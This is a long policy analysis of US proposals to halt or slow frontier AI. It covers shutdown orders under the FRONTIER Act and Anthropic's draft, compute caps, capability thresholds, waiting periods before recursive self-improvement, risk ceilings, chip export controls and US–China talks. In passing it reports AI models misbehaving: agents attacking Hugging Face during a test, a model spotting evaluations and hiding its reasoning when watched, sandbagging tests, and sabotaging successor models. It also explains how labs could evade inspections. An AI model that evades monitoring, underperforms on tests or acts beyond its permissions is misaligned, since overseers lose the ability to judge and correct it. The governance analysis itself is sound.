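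Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, based on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to decide. The developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the Secretary may choose an official to run the hearing, so the department is judging its own decision.

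To keep the model off the market for longer, the Secretary must issue a final order with written reasons. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Once the final order is issued, the developer can challenge it in a federal court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

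A lab could lose up to 45 days of sales before any court examined the evidence. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so one provisional order could have covered all of it. Under the Act, Anthropic could have demanded the government's evidence, and Congress would have received a copy of the order within three days. The Secretary could have withheld the provisional order from the public, but would have had to publish the reasons for lifting it early, apart from sensitive details. The public would probably have learned more than it did in June.

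Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce officials would need a judge's order to stop a model, even if they had decided that it posed an imminent danger. That would protect a lab better against an order like the one in June, because the government would have to show its evidence to an independent judge before the shutdown. The delay could be short, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But a judge may be reluctant to stop a product with hundreds of millions of users on evidence that even specialists dispute.

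Safety advocates complained that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, according to Stanciuc. The draft was also much narrower than what Amodei had asked for in June. He had wanted the government to block models that didn't meet high safety standards, which would have put most of the burden on the lab. Under the draft, a model could fall well short of those standards and stay on sale until the danger was imminent. Even so, an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments", according to Yeni Şafak.

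Both proposals try to stop the government from getting around the new process. Anthropic's draft would forbid other federal agencies and officials from halting a model on their own. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration could try to avoid these limits by claiming a different ground, since the June order cited national security and restricted access by foreigners. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason.

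The fines in the FRONTIER Act are large, but they might not stop a lab from selling a model. A lab with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If one model earned more than $10 million of that, the lab could keep selling it and still make money after paying the maximum daily fine for one violation. The threat of prison is probably the stronger deterrent, because executives would have to serve the sentence themselves.

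The bill made slow progress after July. The House referred it to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). But by 1 December Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

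### A danger that is serious but not imminent

Suppose an independent evaluator tests a model that is already on sale and finds that it can guide a trained biologist through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The lab's filters block most requests for this help, but not all. The evaluator knows of nobody trying to do this, but estimates a 2% chance that someone will use the model to kill more than 50 people in the next year. The lab can build a better filter in two months, but wants to keep selling the model until then.

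Under a licence, the company would have to show that its model still met the standard. If it couldn't, the regulator could suspend the licence or limit it to customers without access to a laboratory. The company would lose some sales, and society would avoid about two months of risk, or roughly a 0.3% chance of the attack.

Anthropic's draft would require the evaluator to tell the Commerce Department about a danger within 72 hours only if it was imminent. The department probably couldn't ask a judge to suspend the model either, because nobody could say that an attack was close.

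The FRONTIER Act has the same 72-hour rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Evaluators of the largest developers must also judge whether the safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator who thought they weren't could call for corrective action. The Commerce Department would write rules on when such action was compulsory, and the pressure on the lab would depend on those rules.

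The Secretary might also be able to stop the model, depending on how a court read the Act. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A 2% chance of mass death exists today, so the Secretary could call it a present risk even though the attack might be months away. The lab would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" meaningless. Congress could settle the question now by specifying whether the risk must be present or the disaster must be near.

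Imminence is a poor test for some of the risks the law is meant to cover. A government may see a cyberattack coming, or notice that agents have escaped from a test. But someone making a virus will work in secret, so the danger may never look imminent before they release it. Small risks also add up. If ten models each had an independent 2% chance per year of causing such an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a year would be about 18%, even though no single model met the imminence test.

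Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards earlier. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, similarly complains that the government could see a great deal but act only on large events. For example, a lab would have to report a loss of control even if it harmed nobody.

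A weaker order with a lower threshold would fill much of the gap. In the invented case, the Commerce Department could give the lab two months to improve its filter, require it to block biology questions from unverified users in the meantime, and suspend the model only if the lab refused. But a lower threshold would give officials more occasions to interfere, which Ball also fears from licensing. Written reasons and a quick appeal to a court would be at least as important for these smaller orders, because the government would issue them more often.

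### Internal models and copied weights

A の power to stop a public release doesn't restrict how a lab uses a model it hasn't released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so an order against selling the main model involved would not have prevented the attack. A lab could also comply with such an order and keep using the model to design its successor.

The FRONTIER Act explicitly lets the Secretary suspend development and internal use. Reports of Anthropic's draft are less clear. Business Today says that it would let the government block a model's "release or deployment", while The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) says "release or usage". If the power covered only release, the draft would have a serious flaw, because it would also forbid other agencies from halting internal use on their own, leaving the federal government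 with less power over unreleased models than it has now.

An order also works only if the lab can carry it out. After OpenAI shut down its research model in July, it took four more days to find another version it had missed. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a bill by Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran that would require developers of the most advanced systems to maintain the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In an emergency, the Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

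A government order to a developer cannot shut down copies of a model on other people's computers. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues note that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. An order to Meta at that point could have stopped the company from sharing more copies, but it could not have recovered the ones already online.

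The FRONTIER Act extends an order to altered versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a lab couldn't evade a ban by retraining the model slightly and renaming it. However, the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A thief, or an unrelated company that had downloaded the weights before the order, would normally fall outside it.

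Congress could extend the law to anyone who hosts or sells a banned model. Large cloud companies and websites would probably obey, which would make copies harder to find and use, but the law would do little about copies kept privately. The government therefore has to decide whether to stop a release before the weights are published, and it has to require good security before they are stolen.

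## Limits on training, self-improvement and foreign development

Before a lab releases a model, someone can steal its weights, the model can escape during a test, or the lab can use it to build its successor. Some proposals therefore limit what a lab may train, or how it may use a new model internally.

People could keep using existing AI products under these limits. In 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety points out that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could stay in use even if companies stopped building anything more powerful. People would miss out on whatever better models would have achieved in the meantime.

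| Limit | What inspectors measure | Who checks | A way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on computing power | Operations in a training run, or the share of chips used for research | Auditors with access to data-centre records | Train more efficiently, or have another company do the work |
| Capability threshold | Test results of models in training | A government agency or licensed testers | Train the model to do badly in tests |
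| Waiting period | A model's age, and what staff use it for | Evaluators inside the lab | Describe the work as safety research |
| Maximum risk | The estimated chance of a catastrophe | Several independent assessors | Press the assessors for a lower estimate |

### Caps on computing power

The simplest cap limits the number of operations in a single training run. Big runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can monitor companies by tracking these scarce resources. It adds that such rules assume AI improves mainly through bigger pretraining runs.

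That assumption has become less safe, as Ball and Ramakrishnan argued about computing thresholds. Lawmakers can count later rounds of training too, as SB 53 does, but labs also keep finding more efficient methods. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a lab could build a model within the cap that would take eight times as much computing power today. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes computing thresholds as an imperfect way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which is easier than deciding which models to ban.

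Another kind of cap limits how much of its hardware a lab can use to improve its models. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, favours this approach. Its *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example in which labs would have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. A lab with 100,000 chips would have 5,000 left for making its models more capable. If the government raised the customers' share to 100%, the rule would amount to a pause, which the group suggests as a stopgap.

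Auditors inside the lab would check how it used its computing power. The lab could still cheat by paying a supposed customer to generate training data and send it back, so the group would ban labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data. The group thinks interviews with potential whistleblowers might be enough to catch violations if the penalties were harsh.

The publication rule is a clever way to handle the difficulty of telling safety research from other research. A lab that used its safety chips to make models more capable would bear the whole cost and share the results with its rivals. But a lab might keep its best methods out of its safety work to avoid publishing them, which would make that work less relevant to the models it sells. The group would start with a share of about 5% and raise it if the results were good.

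### Capability thresholds

In the essay he published on 30 November 2026, Amodei opposed caps on computing power. He would rather stop labs from training or deploying models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify these levels, which he would leave to a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the federal AI standards centre, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

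The agency can't test a model before it is trained, so it would have to predict the model's abilities from smaller ones or interrupt training to test unfinished versions. Either method could miss an ability that appears late. A lab could also train its model to underperform on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks and checking the lab's research records. A model that recognises tests without being trained to is harder to deal with. 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested.

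Altman and Brockman also want labs to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, their essay of the same day, they propose "evolving" limits on superintelligence, which could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. They argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

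Altman and Brockman would focus the first threshold on whether people can monitor what a model is doing, because this has become harder. According to 80,000 Hours, Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it.

They also need a way to measure how capable a model is, and their main candidate is perplexity, which they call their closest approximation of a model's IQ. A language model reads and writes text in pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities *p* that it gave to the *N* tokens that actually came next:

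perplexity = (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*N*</sub>)<sup>−1/*N*</sup>

If the model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A lower figure means better prediction.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented the idea on 22 November. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, he admits that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

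Perplexity is hard to compare across labs partly because they split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same probability to a passage, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 200. If the first has a perplexity of 16, the second has a perplexity of 4, even though they predict the passage equally well. Labs could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would still have to agree on a test passage and keep it out of their training data.

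Pachocki's point about reasoning is the more serious one for a legal limit, because a lab could make a model much better at hard problems without changing its perplexity. This is one reason OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity. It has also decided to publish its perplexity figures over time, which Amodei welcomed as a step towards a common measure. But the figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

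The OpenAI essay is much less developed than Amodei's as a basis for legislation. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei's most specific proposal is a longer, compulsory version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. A lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and safety work would be exempt. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds its successor without human intervention or understanding. He writes that AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

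Evaluators would need to know when training finished, and would have to search the model's activity logs for forbidden research. A determined lab could improve its model in many small steps, none of them "significant", or put off declaring training complete. The AI Futures Project would drop the exemption for safety work if labs abused it.

Eli Lifland, a member of that group, estimated how much time such a rule would buy. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays:

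| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as at Anthropic | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures come from a forecasting model and are highly uncertain. They also assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which Lifland describes as generous. Even so, the wait looks more useful than Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining. In the same model, that delay puts off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

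In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the abilities he fears. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, far more than Lifland's estimate. These totals probably overstate the delay, because a lab would continue its research with an older model while it waited.

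The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer version, under which labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Customers would then probably get a new model before the lab's own researchers could use it to build another, so society would have some time to learn about it. The rule would also postpone when a model could sabotage the training of its successor. If AI turned out not to speed up research much, the rule would barely slow labs' research, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is coming might accept it.

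### A ceiling on risk

The age of a model and the number of chips are only rough guides to danger. A government could instead set a maximum risk. Several outside organisations would work inside each lab and estimate the chance that its activities over the coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would combine their estimates and require the lab to keep the combined figure below, for example, 1% a month.

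A lab with strong evidence of safety could then move faster. A lab that caught its model trying to corrupt its successor would have to withdraw the model, which neither a computing cap nor a waiting period would require. But nobody could prove the assessors' judgments wrong, and labs would press them for lower risk estimates. A government could also use the system to punish a company it disliked, which would be harder with a computing cap that applied equally to everyone.

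The 1% is the group's example, and it is very high. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three labs each ran an independent 1% risk every month, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 42% after 18 months. If the labs slowed down and took 30 months to make the same progress, it would be about 60%. A monthly limit alone could therefore allow more total risk the longer it lasted, so the law would also need to limit the total.

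The group originally thought that this system would be the best option if it were well run and given enough preparation. Lifland now argues that Congress should start with limits on the computing power used for AI research, because current risk assessments depend too much on contested judgment. That seems right for a first law, since auditors can already count chips but nobody can yet tell a 1% risk from a 3% one.

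### Preparing to slow down

In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than a thousand AI lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development. This is a smaller request than asking for a slowdown now. They wrote that companies and countries were under intense pressure not to slow down alone. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the letter had 1,224 signatures when it came out, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

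In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan say the letter rests on three claims: that labs are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good response. They are uncertain about these claims but want the government to take steps now that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown.

Their think tank, the Institute for Progress, proposes a conditional rule. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks. If a lab crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as running existing models and finding new uses for them. The rule would burden companies very little unless the danger appeared, but it would depend on officials noticing the danger in time.

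The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive limits when AI can do all of a lab's software engineering. Its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner, but all want to try milder limits immediately so that governments and auditors can gain experience.

### The opponents

President Trump rejects a slowdown because he thinks China would use it to catch up. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. He also blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

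Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has mainly fought limits on chips. He has long argued that keeping American chips out of China gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market and a reason to improve. This may be true over a decade, but the argument is weaker for the next year or two, when Chinese factories would struggle to replace the best American chips in large numbers. Nvidia loses sales when governments restrict exports or training, so Huang has a large financial interest in the outcome.

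Supporters of open-weight models want researchers and small companies to be able to run and modify AI without permission from a few large firms, and they fear that training limits would give those firms permanent control over access. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, which partly addresses this concern. But the exemption wouldn't help a newcomer that wanted to publish a model as capable as the best closed ones. A law that did allow this would create a loophole, because a lab waiting to use its own new model for research could download somebody else's. The waiting period would therefore have to cover any sufficiently capable model a lab used, whoever had trained it.

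Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down. The objection is overstated, since Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. However, the public would find it harder to judge an order to stop an unfinished model than an order against a product, because only the lab and its inspectors would have seen the model.

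### What a three-month delay would cost

Trump's objection depends on how far ahead the United States is. The AI Futures Project puts China's lag at about four to eight months. Amodei's estimate, also reported by Freedom Bunker, is that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If American labs stopped completely for three months while Chinese labs continued at their usual pace, the lead would shrink as follows:

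| Lead before the delay | Lead afterwards | Share used up |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 month | 75% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 50% |
| 8 months | 5 months | 38% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 25% |

Chinese labs might also slow down during an American halt, because they train on American models' answers and adopt American labs' methods, and would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. By that estimate, a three-month halt would use up roughly a quarter of the available time.

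Amodei's waiting period would use up less of the lead than a complete halt. If it delayed full automation of AI research by two months, as Lifland estimates, it would use up a quarter to half of a four-to-eight-month lead. On most of these estimates, one delay of this size seems unlikely to erase the lead, but several in a row would, unless China slowed down as well.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. That is longer than the lead he believes America has, so American law alone couldn't delay AI that long without letting China go ahead. Lifland's related criticism is that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which probably requires an international agreement.

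Foreign open-weight models are a separate problem because an American limit on training can't stop a foreign company from publishing them, and once they are public, people in the United States can run them. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If the best one is Chinese, it is at least as far behind the American frontier as the best Chinese model overall. An American limit can still delay the arrival of a dangerous ability in these models, partly by giving their developers less to copy.

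A lead is also worth little if a rival can steal the model. The AI Futures Project says that American labs are far from able to keep out a hostile state's hackers. If China stole a new model as soon as an American lab finished it, the lead would fall from months to days. A lab that used a three-month delay to secure its weights might therefore end up with a longer lead than one that kept going. This is the best argument for a unilateral delay, and it applies only if the lab improves its security in that time.

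### Chips and the limits of inspection

Governments can also try to slow foreign labs by limiting the chips they can buy. Amodei and OpenAI support three such bills, which thezvi names as the Chip Security, MATCH and AI Overwatch bills. The Business Times reports that the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad, tighten restrictions on chipmaking equipment sold to China, and ban sales of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

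Export controls work slowly because they don't remove chips that China already has or stop its engineers from using those chips more efficiently. A sales ban would therefore do little about a model that a Chinese lab trained a few months later, but it could limit how many experiments the lab ran over the following years. Smugglers can move chips through other countries, which is why Congress is considering tracking the chips. Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres without importing anything, and Amodei would restrict that remote access too.

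Chip controls therefore support a training limit but do not replace one. They may lengthen the American lead, which would allow a longer safe delay at home, but they do not make American labs use that time well.

An international limit would also need inspections, since each side would suspect the other of cheating. Inside the United States, evaluators with access to a lab's staff and systems could do most of the inspecting. The AI Futures Project thinks these evaluators would be enough, but mentions technical tools that could make cheating harder. Some chips have a sealed area that can certify which program has run there. A lab could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its computing was true without revealing the underlying data.

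These software methods are less reliable if the owner of a data centre can tamper with the hardware, as a government could. For an agreement between states, the group therefore also wants physical devices, such as network taps that record traffic between chips. Training a large model usually requires huge numbers of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas answering a customer's question takes far fewer chips. Inspectors could use this difference to check that a data centre was only serving customers. The group also discusses refitting data centres so that they can run models but not train them.

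None of this reveals a data centre that inspectors don't know about. The group calls such hidden capacity "dark compute" and wants governments to start preventing it from building up. Inspecting hardware also can't show what researchers have learned. A lab could keep to a cap on computing power while its staff worked out a more efficient training method on paper, then use it once the cap ended.

### Talks with China

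In his September essay, Amodei warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. He proposed coordination with China but also supported export controls. China's government responded by describing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should slow down with a country that was trying to keep them behind. The American reply is that the controls give China a reason to negotiate.

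The United States and China did start to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November. Amodei praised the reporting channel in his November essay.

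A hotline could help a government avoid mistaking a runaway agent in another country for a deliberate attack by that country's government, but it wouldn't limit what either side trains. An agreement to limit training would have to deal with secret violations, as Amodei acknowledges in remarks summarised in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The tools for verifying compliance are still mostly ideas.

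The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious plan, in which the United States and China pause frontier research together for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to "a fairy tale" because it needs leaders to set politics and greed aside. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to persuade China that it is serious. If negotiations failed, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Pausing first is risky because it would use up some of the American lead even if China never agreed to anything.

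### The new Congress

Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to 80,000 Hours. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Getting them is plausible for an AI bill, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have also called for action.

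Trump could then veto it. To override him, supporters would need 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. 80,000 Hours thinks an override is unlikely at current levels of concern, or would require weakening the bill until it did little. But it cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want AI safety rules even if they slow development. Voters who agree with that in a poll can still choose a candidate for other reasons.

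Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei and ban superintelligence permanently. Casar renewed his call on the day Amodei's essay came out, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). 80,000 Hours expects "ban superintelligence" to become the popular slogan if there is another shocking incident, because it is easy to explain. A ban is harder to turn into law, because a regulator would have to decide during training whether a model was about to become superintelligent. That would require some version of the capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI have yet to define.

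The most promising way to avoid a veto is to add measures to a bill that the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill. In early December, lawmakers were already negotiating to include the three chip measures in the defence bill due by the end of the year. 80,000 Hours also suggests using must-pass bills to fund CAISSI properly, which would pay for the inspectors that any speed limit on AI would need.

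A security requirement might also attract enough Republican votes to override a veto, because few members of either party want China to be able to steal American models. Congress could forbid labs to train more powerful models until they had fixed their defences. Such a law would limit training in practice, and Trump's argument about China would count in its favour.

Committees can act without 60 votes or the president's signature. They can summon lab executives and question them under oath about which models their labs are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld any alarming test results. Democrats will control those committees from January.
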